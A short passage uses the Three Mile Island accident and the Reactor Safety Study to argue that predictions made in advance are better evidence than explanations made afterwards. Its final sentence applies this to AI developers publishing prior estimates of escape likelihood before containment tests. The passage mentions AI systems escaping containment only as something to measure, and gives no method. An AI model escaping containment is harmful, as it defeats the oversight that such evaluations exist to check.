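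Predictions are better evidence than explanations made afterwards. By 1979 American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough to expect an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, based on the figures in the Reactor Safety Study. Pigford, one of the commissioners, argues in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that because analysts had already predicted an accident of this type, its occurrence was no reason to think reactors more dangerous than before. It was, however, a good reason to trust the study's warning about small breaks. AI developers could produce similar evidence by publishing, before a round of tests, how likely they think each sort of escape is, and then reporting how many runs stayed contained as well as how many escaped.
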